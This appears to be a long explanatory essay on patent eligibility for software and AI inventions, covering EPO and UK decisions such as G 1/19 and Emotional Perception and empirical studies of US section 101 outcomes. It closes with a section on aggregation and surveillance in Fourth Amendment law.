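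In *T 258/03* (2004), an EPO board of appeal disagreed with the examiners' reason for refusing an application, which was that it claimed a business method. The claim included a server, client computers and a network, and the board held that a method involving technical means is an invention. It declined to consider how ordinary the equipment was, because that would bring back the comparison with earlier technology. It also accepted that, by this reasoning, even writing with pen and paper has technical character. In *Benson*, by contrast, the fact that a person could do the conversion without a machine had counted against the applicant.

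Hitachi still lost, because the board ignored part of the claim when it considered inventive step. This rule comes from an earlier decision, COMVIK, about a phone card with two identities that let a user charge business and private calls separately. Under COMVIK, only features that contribute to the invention's technical character can support an inventive step. A commercial aim, such as splitting the phone bill, becomes part of the problem to be solved, and the examiner asks whether the technical solution would have been obvious to an engineer who already had that aim.

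The technical parts of Hitachi's claim, sending and storing the bids, were already present in an earlier auction system. The rules for choosing the winner dealt only with prices. Hitachi argued that these rules solved the technical problem of network delay. The board replied that Hitachi had changed the auction so that delays no longer mattered, and had not used technical means to deal with them. An auctioneer could have run the same auction by collecting written bids. The invention was therefore "mere automation," and ingenuity in the rules could not count.

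A human auctioneer would probably settle a tie by looking for the highest maximum, but Hitachi's server raised the price little by little. The board thought this step might be technical, even in a business method, because it was designed to suit a computer. But it decided that the step was routine programming and therefore obvious. Twelve years later, the Federal Circuit in *McRO* also gave weight to the computer's different way of working.

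### What G 1/19 added

Lawyers call the first part of this test the "any hardware" approach. The Enlarged Board endorsed it, along with COMVIK, in the EPO's *G 0001/19* (2021), usually written G 1/19. The case was about simulating crowds, for instance to check whether people could leave a stadium or railway station quickly in an emergency. The software gave each simulated pedestrian a destination, a preferred speed and a personal space. It chose the pedestrian's next step partly by calculating a score:

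> Dissatisfaction = inconvenience (the cost of changing direction) + frustration (the cost of changing speed)

The examiners refused a patent because they thought the computer was the only technical part. On appeal, a board asked the Enlarged Board whether a simulation could solve a technical problem even if it affected nothing outside the computer.

The Enlarged Board answered that it could, if it had a technical effect beyond running on a computer. Simulating something that worked on technical principles was not enough, so a program could model a building accurately without making a technical contribution. Just Patent Law (2021) quotes a further warning that calculated data about a system's physical behavior "usually cannot establish the technical character of an invention," even when the data are accurate.

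The decision also described the EPO's test as having three steps in practice:

1. Does the claim involve any technical means, such as a computer? If so, it is an invention.
2. Which features help to solve a technical problem? The examiner sets the others aside.
3. Given earlier technology, would the remaining features have been obvious?

The Enlarged Board called the second of these an "intermediate step" and acknowledged that the first hurdle may have become easier to clear and an inventive step harder to show. A technical contribution can come from measurements that go into the computer, from signals that control a machine, or from improvements inside the computer, such as better use of storage. Diehr's rubber press would have made the first two kinds of contribution, and DeepMind's method of preventing forgetting could probably have made the third. Even a mathematical formula can count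 if it works together with the technical features to solve a technical problem.

The test also removes a difficulty with *Alice*, in which a computer added nothing to the claim partly because computers were everywhere. Under the European test, a computer always gets the claim past the first step, however common computers are. At the third step, examiners always treat a general-purpose computer as already known.

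### A song recommender reaches the UK Supreme Court

For almost twenty years British courts used a different test. The Court of Appeal in England set it out in *Aerotel* in October 2006, and NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026) quotes part of it. The examiner interpreted the claim, identified its contribution to existing knowledge, asked whether that contribution fell solely within the excluded categories, and checked whether it was actually technical. The test kept the contribution approach that the EPO had abandoned. An EPO board rejected *Aerotel* the following month as inconsistent with the treaty.

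Emotional Perception AI wanted to patent a system that recommends music, videos or text likely to produce the same emotional response as something the user already enjoys. It uses artificial neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple calculations. In the music example described in CMS's *Emotional perception reaches the top*, one network scores how similar two songs are musically, and a second, semantic network compares what they mean to people. Adjusting the scores to take account of each other produces a single network that can recommend songs that are alike in both ways.

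A hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office applied *Aerotel* to this system and refused the application as a computer program as such. Applying the same test, the High Court allowed the company's appeal, but the Court of Appeal restored the refusal in 2024.

The company then won unanimously in the Supreme Court on February 11, 2026. According to the official summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the justices abandoned *Aerotel* because Article 52(2) concerns only whether something is an invention, and novelty and inventive step are assessed later. British courts don't have to follow the EPO's Enlarged Board, but the justices thought they should unless convinced that it was wrong or had gone beyond reasonable disagreement.

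The justices next considered whether a neural network is a computer program. The company argued that "computer" in the treaty meant a conventional digital computer. The justices refused to tie the treaty to whichever technology was common, since that would leave out old analogue computers and future quantum ones. They defined a program as a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow to manipulate data. A neural network fits this definition, and because it can run on many kinds of hardware, it isn't hardware. The justices didn't make the exclusion depend on how a program is created, so it didn't matter that nobody writes a network's weights line by line. They applied words from 1973 to a very different kind of software without changing their meaning, which makes the ruling a clear example of transfer.

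The company won the appeal despite losing that argument. A neural network can only run on a physical machine, so the claim involved technical means and was more than a program "as such." The justices described this first requirement as a "very low hurdle."

The justices left the harder work to the Intellectual Property Office, which had to carry out the intermediate step and then decide whether the invention was new and inventive. They declined to define that step further for computer programs because no British tribunal had applied it and they had heard no detailed argument about it. They also allowed British examiners to keep their own method of judging obviousness, known as *Pozzoli*, in which the examiner identifies how the claim differs from earlier knowledge and asks whether those differences would have been obvious to a skilled person. AIPPI's *Emotional Perception AI* calls *Pozzoli*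 and the intermediate step "uncomfortable bedfellows."

### After the judgment

The company still has no patent. The Intellectual Property Office found in an examination report of May 28, 2026, that the claims lacked an inventive step, according to GJE's *Emotional Perception the story continues*. A hearing officer later refused the application again. On October 2, World IP Review's *UKIPO's veto of Emotional Perception patent is 'not good for the economy'* reported that the company's counsel accused the office of "archaic thinking," while the hearing officer maintained that the reasoning followed the Supreme Court's.

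The Office also issued general instructions on July 14. Marks & Clerk's *Rewriting the rules* explains that examiners must reconsider existing objections without using *Aerotel* and must judge obviousness by the *Pozzoli* method. It also says the courts may have to decide what counts as technical character, and whether examiners should assess it before or after comparing the claim with earlier technology. The order could matter a great deal, because examiners who make the comparison before filtering the claim need to classify only its new features.

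The refusal is less surprising than it looks after a win in the Supreme Court, because that court replaced the Court of Appeal's test without deciding whether a better recommendation is a technical effect. The Court of Appeal had held that it is not, because its effect on the user is subjective and cognitive (Mathys & Squire, 2024). If a better recommendation isn't technical, the trained network that produces it may not count toward an inventive step, leaving little except ordinary hardware.

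The company reasonably replies that its system also produces recommendations faster. But Hitachi's case suggests that the speed has to come from a technical improvement, and a quicker way to choose a song may only be an improvement in the method of choosing.

Other British applicants are also unlikely to see much change. Mathys & Squire's *After Emotional Perception* (2026) notes that nobody had shown the Supreme Court an application that would come out differently under the new test. Whether the change raises or lowers the overall standard is still unclear, according to Wolters Kluwer's *UK Supreme Court changes the approach to patentability of Computer Implemented Inventions*.

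### Alice's claim in Europe

If Alice Corporation had applied to the EPO for a patent on the settlement method in claim 33, an examiner might have rejected the claim at the first step because it doesn't mention a computer. The EPO accepts that a claim can imply a computer, but the mere possibility of using one is not enough. Adding the words "using a computer" would have overcome the rejection. Alice's claims to a computer system would have passed that step without amendment.

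At the intermediate step, the examiner would have set aside the rules for updating the shadow accounts and refusing trades, because they reduce the risk that a bank will lose money, which is a financial problem. Storing the balances and sending instructions to banks are technical, but ordinary computers already did both. At the third step, a programmer given the whole settlement scheme would almost certainly have found it obvious to put it on a computer, so Alice would have lost in Europe too.

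The two routes differ more in what the decision-maker has to know. A European examiner wouldn't need the 1896 study that the US Supreme Court cited, because a financial scheme can't support an inventive step even if it is new. The librarian's new rule for deciding whom to trust couldn't support one either, however brilliant it was.

The EPO's first step can be easy to pass because the office applies the excluded categories again at the second. Ordinary American obviousness law has no such filter, so it might not stop a program that applied the librarian's rule. Americans who admire the European approach would have to adopt both steps. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act would make eligibility easier to establish but would not add a filter to the obviousness test.

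| | American route | European route |
|---|---|---|
| Result for Alice's claim | Ineligible | An invention, but obvious |
| When it fails | At eligibility, sometimes early in a lawsuit | At inventive step, after a comparison with earlier technology |
| Would a newer settlement scheme help? | Perhaps, at step one | No |

Hopeless applications take more work to refuse under the European route. An examiner has to search earlier technology and assess inventive step before refusing a claim that might have failed sooner under *Aerotel*. Berry and Nathani point out in *Emotional Perception AI* that more British applications will now reach this stage. The extra work may be modest when the only technical feature is an ordinary computer, which is easy to find in earlier technology.

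If a patent office grants a bad patent, though, an American defendant has the advantage. A European defendant can rarely end the suit early on eligibility and will usually have to prove that the invention was obvious. A competitor can avoid some of this litigation by opposing a European patent at the EPO within nine months of its grant, but a small company may not know about the patent until the owner sues.

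### Is "technical" any clearer than "abstract"?

Critics can fairly say that Europe has replaced one undefined word with another, because it requires an invention to solve a technical problem by technical means without saying what "technical" means. In G 1/19, the Enlarged Board refused to define the word and declined to answer a general question about how to tell whether a simulation solves a technical problem.

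The closest thing to a definition of "technical" comes from a 1969 German case about breeding red doves. The court described an invention as an instruction for using "controllable natural forces" to achieve a predictable result. The Enlarged Board has said that this standard still holds, but in G 1/19 it wanted to leave room for new technology and changes in society.

Defenders of the European approach can reply that the treaty gives examiners some fixed points. It excludes business methods and games, whereas American judges had to decide for themselves whether hedging was abstract. Later decisions have added more fixed points. Mathys & Squire list sensor data, medical images and improvements to a computer's internal operation as technical, and financial methods and recommendations for human users as generally non-technical. The same machine-learning technique can count as technical or not,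 depending on what it is used for.

Examiners also sort a claim feature by feature, so they don't have to sum up the invention in a phrase. This only partly answers Justice Stevens' complaint that the majority in *Bilski* had reduced the application to the word "hedging," because an examiner still has to describe the problem that the features solve. For example, Hitachi thought it had solved network delay, but the board thought Hitachi had rewritten the rules of an auction.

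The reply works well for claims like Alice's but less well for borderline ones. Mathys & Squire describe a series of British applications by Landmark Graphics for software that models underground rock. Hearing officers allowed most of them in 2018 but in 2023 refused a later one, for a model covering every scale from the whole planet down to the pores in a rock. The firm suggests that the earlier software solved a technical problem in modeling physical reality, while the later model only presented information in a more sophisticated way. The distinction is plausible, but a geologist might reasonably doubt it. Similarly, in medical software, image processing usually counts as technical, while predictions that help a doctor choose a treatment often do not.

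## How predictable eligibility decisions are

Arguments about the word "technical" mostly concern borderline software. American judges complain more broadly that they can't tell how a case will come out under the *Alice* test. Paul Michel, who spent 22 years on the Federal Circuit, asked a Senate subcommittee in 2019 how examiners, trial judges and investors could predict eligibility rulings if a judge with that much experience couldn't. In 2020, after the Federal Circuit had tied six to six over a patent on making driveshafts, Judge Moore wrote that its judges were "at a loss as to how to uniformly apply § 101." The trial judge in *McRO* compared the test to "I know it when I see it," Justice Stewart's remark about obscenity.

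In a 2019 survey by Sipe, federal trial judges rated eligibility the least settled part of patent law. Lawyers and companies who answered a Patent Office request for comments called the test "unworkable" and a "nightmare." *Patent Law 101* (Sipe, 2024) collects these complaints and many more.

Yet the Federal Circuit affirms almost nine in ten of the eligibility rulings it reviews, apparently a higher share than for any other patent issue that researchers have followed over time. The complaints and the affirmances can both be genuine, because people use "predictable" for at least four different things:

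- **Forecasting.** A lawyer who reads a claim can say how a court will rule on it.
- **Agreement between courts.** The Federal Circuit reaches the same result as the trial judge or the Patent Office.
- **Agreement between judges.** The result doesn't depend on which judges hear the appeal.
- **Stability.** The same claim would get the same answer a few years later.

A good score can mean that the test is clear or only that patent owners nearly always lose, since a court that struck down every patent would score perfectly on all four measures.

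### Patent attorneys as forecasters

Reinecke (2019), in *Is the Supreme Court's Patentable Subject Matter Test Overly Ambiguous*, asked 231 patent attorneys to predict how courts would rule on software claims from real lawsuits, then compared their answers with the trial judges' rulings. The attorneys were right 60 to 67 percent of the time, according to a review on the patent law blog Written Description. Reinecke concluded that the test was clearer than its critics had suggested, though no "beacon of absolute clarity."

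Whether 60 to 67 percent is a good score depends on how often courts were upholding patents at the time. The reviewer cited a count in which courts found 66 percent of challenged claims invalid in the period just before *McRO* and 50 percent between that decision and April 2017, when the survey's cases end. Someone who always answered "ineligible" would have been right about as often in the earlier period as the best attorneys were in the survey, but only about half the time in the later period. If the survey's claims were typical of the later period, the attorneys' knowledge made them 10 to 17 percentage points more accurate than that person.

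The attorneys might have done better with more effort. Reinecke noted that they spent little time on each claim and had limited information, while a lawyer advising a client would normally read the whole patent. Attorneys who write patent applications were more accurate than those who litigate.

The attorneys also did better on claims that courts had rejected than on claims that courts had upheld. The reviewer took this to mean that a lawyer who expects a claim to survive will be wrong at least half the time, but that doesn't follow. Suppose courts upheld 50 claims out of 100, and the attorneys correctly identified 40 of the 50 rejected claims but only 25 of the 50 upheld ones:

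| | Attorneys said this about | Courts agreed on | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eligible" | 35 claims | 25 | 71% |
| "Ineligible" | 65 claims | 40 | 62% |

These invented numbers give an overall score of 65 percent, in line with the survey. Lawyers would then be right more often when they predicted that a court would uphold a claim than when they predicted that it wouldn't. The errors would most hurt inventors whose lawyers had talked them out of claims that a court would have upheld.

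### Do lower tribunals and the Federal Circuit agree?

Datzov and Rantanen (2025), in *Predictable Unpredictability*, examined all 386 eligibility decisions that the Federal Circuit issued between *Mayo* in March 2012 and the end of 2023. The court fully affirmed 87.6 percent of the rulings it reviewed, including 85 of 89 from the Patent Office and 85.3 percent of those from district courts. By comparison, it has affirmed about 69 percent of district court decisions overall, and for a long time it affirmed only about half of the rulings on claim construction (deciding what the words of a claim mean).

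The researchers also looked for lower tribunals that had reached the right result for the wrong reason. Of the 166 affirmances with a written opinion, they found only seven in which the Federal Circuit had pointed out a legal error. In two of these, the trial judge had described the abstract idea too broadly. In another, the judge had quoted the trial ruling in *Enfish*, which the Federal Circuit had reversed.

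This method catches only the errors that appeals judges chose to mention. In 44.6 percent of these decisions, the Federal Circuit affirmed with a one-word order that gave no reasons. Datzov and Rantanen didn't compare the lower rulings with the opinions themselves, partly because deciding what counted as an error would have been too subjective.

Skeptics have another explanation for the high affirmance rate. If a question has no right answer, an appeals judge has no reason to overturn whichever answer the trial judge picked. The law firm Knobbe Martens calls this implausible, since appeals judges mostly consider eligibility afresh and should have no trouble reversing a ruling they think is wrong. Datzov and Rantanen's best evidence for the same point is that the Federal Circuit treated the two kinds of district court ruling very differently:

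| Trial judge's ruling | Appeals | Affirmed in full | Share affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 270 | 237 | 87.8% |
| Eligible | 22 | 13 | 59.1% |

The appeals judges reversed nine of the 22 rulings that had upheld patents, so they clearly weren't deferring to the trial judges in those cases. But a vague test applied by judges who lean toward ineligibility could produce the same numbers. It is also hard to conclude much from 22 cases, because two different results would have moved the affirmance rate by nine points.

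### The forecaster who always says "affirmed"

The two rows of that table are so unequal because most rulings in favor of eligibility never reach the Federal Circuit. When a trial judge finds a patent ineligible, the case ends and the owner can appeal immediately. When the judge finds it eligible, the case continues. The parties may then settle, the owner may lose because the defendant's product didn't infringe, or the defendant may decide that obviousness is a better argument on appeal.

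District courts upheld patents much more often overall than in the cases that were decided on appeal. Lemley and Zyontz (2020), in *Does Alice Target Patent Trolls?*, hand-coded nearly a thousand eligibility rulings from the first five years after *Alice*. Datzov and Rantanen report that, in these results, the share of district court rulings that went against the patent fell from around 70 percent in 2014 to less than 40 percent in 2019. Of the district court rulings that reached a decision on appeal, about 92 percent had gone against the patent.

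A forecaster who knew no patent law and always answered "affirmed" would have been right about 338 of the 386 Federal Circuit decisions, a better score than any group of attorneys achieved in Reinecke's survey. But the forecast would be useless to a client who wants to know whether an appeal is one of the other 48. The attorneys also had a harder task, because they were judging claims from a period when courts upheld about half.

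The courts' agreement with each other needs a similar check. Leaving aside one mixed ruling, trial judges found the patent ineligible in 92.5 percent of the appealed district court cases, and the Federal Circuit ended up finding it ineligible in about 84.2 percent. Suppose each court had drawn its answers blindly from a hat containing those proportions:

> Agreement by chance = (0.925 × 0.842) + (0.075 × 0.158) ≈ 0.79

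Random draws from the two hats would agree 79 percent of the time, and the real courts agreed about 86 percent of the time. That doesn't show that the judges were guessing, because careful judges would have produced similar numbers if nearly all the appealed patents were as weak as Alice's. An affirmance rate alone can't show whether the test is clear or the cases were easy.

Datzov and Rantanen doubt that the appealed cases were easy. They argue that sensible parties settle the easy cases, so those that reach a decision on appeal should be the hardest. They also checked whether cases that ended at the very start explained the result. The court affirmed 86.4 percent of those, and 82.7 percent of the rulings at summary judgment, a later stage at which the judge considers the evidence. That comparison is useful, but the settlement argument fits these cases poorly, because an owner whose patent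 a judge has just struck down has little left to bargain with and may as well appeal.

Others think many of the appeals were easy. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, who reviewed a draft of the study for Jotwell, suggested that defendants may be using eligibility to get rid of clearly invalid patents early. That would be a sensible use of the test, but it would make the test look more predictable than it is for a typical patent.

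*Can a Court Change the Law by Saying Nothing?* (Gugliuzza and Lemley, 2018) helps explain why lawyers have the opposite impression. In the three years after *Alice*, the Federal Circuit made 104 eligibility decisions and found the patent valid in only 7.7 percent of them. In its precedential opinions, which bind later panels, the figure was 21.2 percent. The court issued more than fifty one-word affirmances against patent owners and none in their favor. Lawyers learn the law from the precedential opinions, so they read mostly about the harder cases and see owners win almost three times as often as they do overall.

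### Which judges hear the appeal

The Federal Circuit normally assigns three judges at random to each appeal, which Sipe treated as a natural experiment. Over many appeals, strict and lenient judges should receive similar patents, so a lasting difference in their results probably comes from the judges. Sipe coded every eligibility decision up to 2023, claim by claim, and sorted the judges by how often they had upheld patents. Panels with a majority of strict judges were about twice as likely to find a patent ineligible as panels with a majority of lenient ones.

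Random assignment balances the cases judges get only on average, and even the busiest judges had heard only about a hundred of these appeals. One group could still have drawn weaker patents by luck, so Sipe controlled for other important characteristics of the cases. If strict panels had happened to get more business method patents, for example, controlling for patent type would show whether strict and lenient panels still differed on patents of the same kind. Sipe found that the gap between strict and lenient panels remained after adding the controls.

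"Twice as likely" presumably refers to odds, because the chance of losing was already too high to double. According to Datzov and Rantanen, the judges with more than thirty decisions in Sipe's data favored eligibility between 3.2 and 20.4 percent of the time. If a lenient panel upholds 20 patents in 100, the odds against the owner are 4 to 1. Doubling them to 8 to 1 means that a strict panel upholds about 11. The owner's chance of winning falls by nearly half, but about 91 of the 100 patents could get the same result from either panel.

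Datzov and Rantanen object that Sipe sorted the judges by the same votes the sorting was meant to explain. If a coin that lands heads eight times in ten is labeled a "heads coin", finding that heads coins land heads more often reveals little. This flaw probably exaggerates the effect, but they accept that the choice of judges can matter. They point to a broader study of patent appeals that sorted judges by a separate set of cases and also found that panels made a difference.

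Their main reply is that judges differ just as much on the rest of patent law. In their own count, the most lenient judge favored eligibility 12.8 percentage points more often than the strictest, compared with a gap of 14.7 points across all patent issues in the broader study. But the ratio between the highest and lowest rates is larger on eligibility. Those rates ran from 3.5 to 16.3 percent, almost a fivefold difference, while the rates across all patent issues ran from 16.4 to 31.1 percent, less than twofold. A patent owner would care more about the ratio, although each judge's eligibility rate depends on only a few votes.

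Federal Circuit judges rarely dissent about eligibility. Datzov and Rantanen counted 25 dissents in the 386 decisions, or 6.5 percent, compared with 7.9 percent in other patent cases. This is compatible with Sipe's result, because dissents should be rare if strict and lenient panels would disagree about roughly nine patents in a hundred. Some judges may also go along with a result they mildly disagree with, and nobody can count those cases.

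Judges dissented at a much higher rate when patent owners won. In 12 cases, the dissenting judge would have found the patent ineligible when the majority did not. In seven, the dissenting judge would have found it eligible when the majority did not, and the other six involved partial disagreement. The court ruled for patent owners in only about 40 to 50 of the 386 decisions and against them in about 330, so a judge dissented in roughly a quarter of the wins but only about 2 percent of the losses. Most of the decisions on which the judges agreed were rulings that patents were ineligible.

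### How the answers have changed over time

Eligibility outcomes have changed since *Alice*, even though Congress hasn't changed section 101 and the Supreme Court hasn't decided another eligibility case. Lemley and Zyontz found that the rate of district court invalidations fell, which may have several causes. Owners of the weakest patents may have lost early or stopped suing, applicants may have written better claims, and *Berkheimer* made it harder for judges to dismiss some cases at the start. The falling rate therefore doesn't prove that judges would have decided the same claim differently in 2019.

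The Patent Office has shifted more abruptly. Lemley and Zyontz write that the Office effectively told examiners in its January 2019 guidelines to ignore the Federal Circuit's decisions. The court replied that it respected the Office's expertise but was not bound by its guidance.

The second step of the *Alice* test has gone in and out of use. In April 2018, the Office told examiners to support any finding that a technique was conventional. In the six months before that, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board reversed examiners on this step in about 5 or 6 percent of eligibility appeals, according to Michael Shepherd, a patent lawyer. By November 2022, such reversals had become "vanishingly rare" (Shepherd 2022, *Why PTAB 'Step 2B' Reversal Rates Are Falling*). In October 2025, in *Ex parte Mercer*, the board again demanded evidence that claimed techniques were conventional.

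The best long series on the board comes from a group of patent lawyers in Chicago who have counted its eligibility decisions every year since 2021. When they began, Borella and Hatzenbihler (2022) guessed from experience that the board upheld 75 to 80 percent of examiners' eligibility rejections. The actual figure was 87.1 percent, so even specialists had underestimated how often applicants lost. Borella and DeGroft bring the series up to the end of 2025:

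| Period | Eligibility rejections that the board upheld |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 87.1% |
| 2022 | 88.4% |
| 2023 | 91% |
| 2024 | 88.6% |
| January to September 2025 | 88.3% |
| October to December 2025 | 75.4% |

For comparison, the board upholds roughly 60 percent of rejections across all grounds. The drop at the end of 2025 followed John Squires' arrival as director and the decision in *Desjardins* that September. Over the year, the board upheld 829 of 977 eligibility rejections. Judging by the quarterly rates, it decided about 260 of these appeals in the last three months, and about 30 more applicants won than would have at the earlier rate. Chance is very unlikely to explain a change of that size.

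The method slightly overstates how often applicants lost, because Borella and DeGroft counted a decision as upholding the rejection if even one claim failed. It also leaves out cases in which the board raised eligibility itself. Those cases fell too, from 13 in the third quarter to five in the fourth. In *PTAB Responds to Director Squires with 101 Reversals*, Crouch (2025) described the same shift within a month of the new director's policy. Crouch later found, in *PTAB Doubles Section 101 Reversal Rate Under Director Squires*, that the board reversed 8 to 12 percent of eligibility rejections for most of 2024 and early 2025, then 18 percent in October and 29 percent in November.

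The change helped some applicants much more than others. In the unit that examines computer architecture and software, the board upheld only 48.3 percent of rejections in the last quarter, down from between 75 and 86 percent in previous years. In the unit that includes business methods, the rate fell much less, from above 95 percent to 86.8 percent. An applicant who claimed an old business practice performed on an ordinary computer was still very likely to lose.

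One quarter is too short a period to show how long the change will last. Later figures will be harder to interpret. Examiners wrote most of that quarter's rejections before Squires took office. As they adopt the new policy, they should stop making the weaker rejections, so mostly strong ones will reach the board. The board's affirmance rate could then climb back toward 90 percent even if the Office has become permanently friendlier to software. If the Office grants more doubtful patents, judges will have more of them to strike down, and the Federal Circuit's run of rulings against computerized practices in autumn 2026 suggests that they will do so.

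### Language models as examiners

If eligibility decisions follow a pattern, software should be able to learn it. Ouellette mentions that Ben Dugan trained an AI classifier on the Patent Office's eligibility decisions in 2018. Language models have done badly at the harder job of writing an examiner's report from scratch.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PatRe*, collected the examination records of 480 recent American patents, asked ten models to act as the examiner, and compared each model's grounds for rejection with those in the real examiner's report. The models did worst on eligibility. They missed 48.8 percent of the eligibility problems that examiners had found, compared with only 7.6 percent of the obviousness problems, and their rate of alleging eligibility problems that examiners had not found was 72.8 percent.

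Part of that contrast arises because obviousness is much more common, just as a model can score well by always answering "affirmed". Obviousness accounted for 415 of the 1,024 rejections in the records and eligibility for only 55. A model that alleged obviousness almost every time would miss very few obviousness rejections, but it would have to identify the eligibility problems individually. The eligibility figures are also rough because there are so few examples.

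The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Most were small or already out of date, so the results don't show what the strongest current systems can do. The records also come only from applications that ended in a patent, which leaves out inventors who gave up or lost on appeal. Wang and colleagues treated the examiner's decision as the correct answer, but an examiner has about 19 hours on average for a whole application, and the board's recent reversals show that examiners and their own office can disagree about eligibility.

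### What an applicant can know when filing

An inventor about to file wants to know whether the claim would survive a challenge years later. None of these studies answers that question, because they all start from existing disputes, and most patents never go through litigation or an appeal to the board. The attorneys judged litigated claims, and the board saw only rejections that applicants thought worth appealing.

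The inventor also has less information than anyone in the studies. The examiner may require changes to the claim, and the Office currently takes about 20 months to send a first response. Nobody knows which court would hear a lawsuit. Lemley and Zyontz's data show large differences among district courts that had decided at least ten eligibility cases. Some found the patent invalid 80 percent of the time and others less than 40 percent. Datzov and Rantanen reasonably reply that the courts had different kinds of patents and different procedures. The Eastern District of Texas, for instance, used to require defendants to get permission before filing an eligibility motion. But an inventor still can't choose which of these courts will hear a future dispute.

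The law may also change in the meantime. Datzov and Rantanen note that many of the patents judges struck down predated *Mayo* or *Alice*, and they consider it unfair to count those against the test. That is right if the question is whether judges can apply the test consistently, but it doesn't help an owner who invested in a patent under the old rules. Sipe gives the example of CareDx, which had a new way to detect organ rejection from DNA in the blood. The company had patents, outside investment, successful clinical studies and Medicare approval before a court ruled the method ineligible.

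A direct test would be to ask attorneys for their predictions on the day of filing, seal the answers and wait for rulings. Most of the predictions would never be tested, because nobody would challenge the patents. The patents that were challenged would be unusual, probably valuable ones with determined opponents.

The imaginary library could still be confident that its first lending claim, which used an ordinary neural network to predict returns, would fail in court, because judges have agreed about claims like it for a decade. It would know much less about the version in which adjusting the network made the system faster. Most inventors who have read the cases will try to write a claim of that second kind. On those claims, the board has just changed its position on software, the attorneys made more of their mistakes, and the judges are most likely to dissent.

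## When many lawful acts add up to something else

Federal Circuit judges have consistently refused to treat a computer's speed as a reason to uphold a patent. That fits patent law, which rewards what the inventor added. But most other rules exist to prevent harm, and the harm can depend on how often people do something. For those rules, speed is the main reason to doubt that a machine's act has the same effect as a person's.

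American police may follow a car on public roads without a warrant. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated that secretly following someone with a team of five cars costs $275 an hour, or about $185,000 for four weeks around the clock. A GPS tracker could do the same job for about $240. Police would rarely spend $185,000 on anyone but a major suspect, but at $240 they could track almost anybody.

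The argument from aggregation, which means treating many small acts as one larger act, goes like this:

1. The law lets people do a certain act, such as watching a car on a public road.
2. When the rule took shape, the act cost time and money, so people did it only occasionally.
3. Lawmakers and judges therefore weighed the harm of occasional acts.
4. A machine does the act almost for free, so its owner can do it constantly.
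5. The total does a kind of harm that no single act does.

If all five steps hold, permission to do each act doesn't settle whether the law should permit all of them together. Permitting them all may still be worthwhile, for example if it helps the police find stolen cars. But someone has to make that decision, and applying the old rule unchanged skips it.

The fifth step needs the most support, because many harmless facts could still be harmless when combined. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington gave an example in a case about a drug suspect whose car the police had tracked for four weeks. A woman's visit to a gynecologist reveals little by itself, but it reveals much more if she goes to a baby supply store a few weeks later. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, after the way small tiles together form a picture.

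### The sum of many zeros

The usual reply is that legality can't depend on how many lawful acts someone does. When the Washington court refused to reconsider its ruling, Chief Judge David Sentelle objected that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." On this view, if watching a car for one minute violates nobody's rights, watching it for four weeks doesn't either.

The law often ignores a harm because it is too small to bother with, but many small harms can add up to a large one. Some laws already take repetition into account. Most stalking laws require repeated conduct, so following a person once usually isn't stalking, but doing it every day can be. In the 1976 Copyright Act, passed after photocopiers had made copying cheap, Congress let libraries obtain copies of journal articles from one another, but not in "such aggregate quantities as to substitute for a subscription."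 A national commission then interpreted this to mean that a library could request no more than five recent articles from the same journal in a year.

A threshold of six is arbitrary, but librarians can apply it. Police officers have no such number to follow when a judge decides afterward that they watched someone for too long. Orin Kerr, a law professor who studies police searches, raised this objection in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). An officer who starts watching a suspect lawfully on Monday may be breaking the law by some later day without knowing which one. It is also unclear whether the officer has to include what a colleague saw or a toll booth recorded.

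Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that courts should become suspicious when a new technique is at least ten times cheaper than the old one. This gives judges a number and directly addresses the part of the argument about cost. But a lower cost doesn't show that the police have learned anything intimate, so courts would also need to make some judgment about harm.

### Records that anyone could find

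The Supreme Court accepted a version of the aggregation argument in a 1989 case. A reporter and a press group had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept such records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. It compiled them from arrests, charges and convictions that local courts and police had often already made public.

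The journalists argued that Medico could have no privacy interest in public facts, but the justices unanimously ruled against them in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Justice Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses around the country and a computerized summary in one place. People with old convictions had benefited from what the Court called "practical obscurity," meaning that the facts were public but so hard to collect that hardly anyone did.

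The justices could count the difficulty of collecting the facts as part of someone's privacy without making up a new rule, because the Freedom of Information Act told them to consider whether releasing a law enforcement record would unjustifiably invade that privacy. Judges in other cases may lack such a statute. The decision also stopped only the government from handing over its compilation. A company could still build one by sending people or software to every courthouse, and many companies now sell such background reports.

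### From a beeper to a phone

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. Since the late 1960s, courts have generally found a search when the police intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If a police action isn't a search, the amendment doesn't limit it, and the police may do it to anyone for no reason.

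In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used its signal to help them follow a car from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone beside the road could have seen the car go by, and officers could have learned the same things by watching. The test that replaces an algorithm with "a guy named Bob" relies on the same reasoning. But the Court added that "different constitutional principles" might apply if the police ever became able to keep constant watch on anyone they liked.

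The police came much closer to that with GPS. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), they attached a tracker to a suspected drug dealer's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Washington court had relied on the mosaic theory in this case. The Supreme Court agreed that there had been a search, but the majority's reason was that the officers had physically interfered with the car. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought long-term tracking invaded privacy. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that people had never expected the police to record every movement of a car for weeks, because that had been too difficult and expensive. He declined to say when the tracking had become a search, only that four weeks was surely too long.

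In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of electronics store robberies got phone company records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to, an average of 101 locations a day. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people carry their phones almost everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices. The records also covered everyone, so the police could pick a suspect today and look up where that person had been months earlier. Roberts declined to decide whether the police could get fewer than seven days of records without a warrant.

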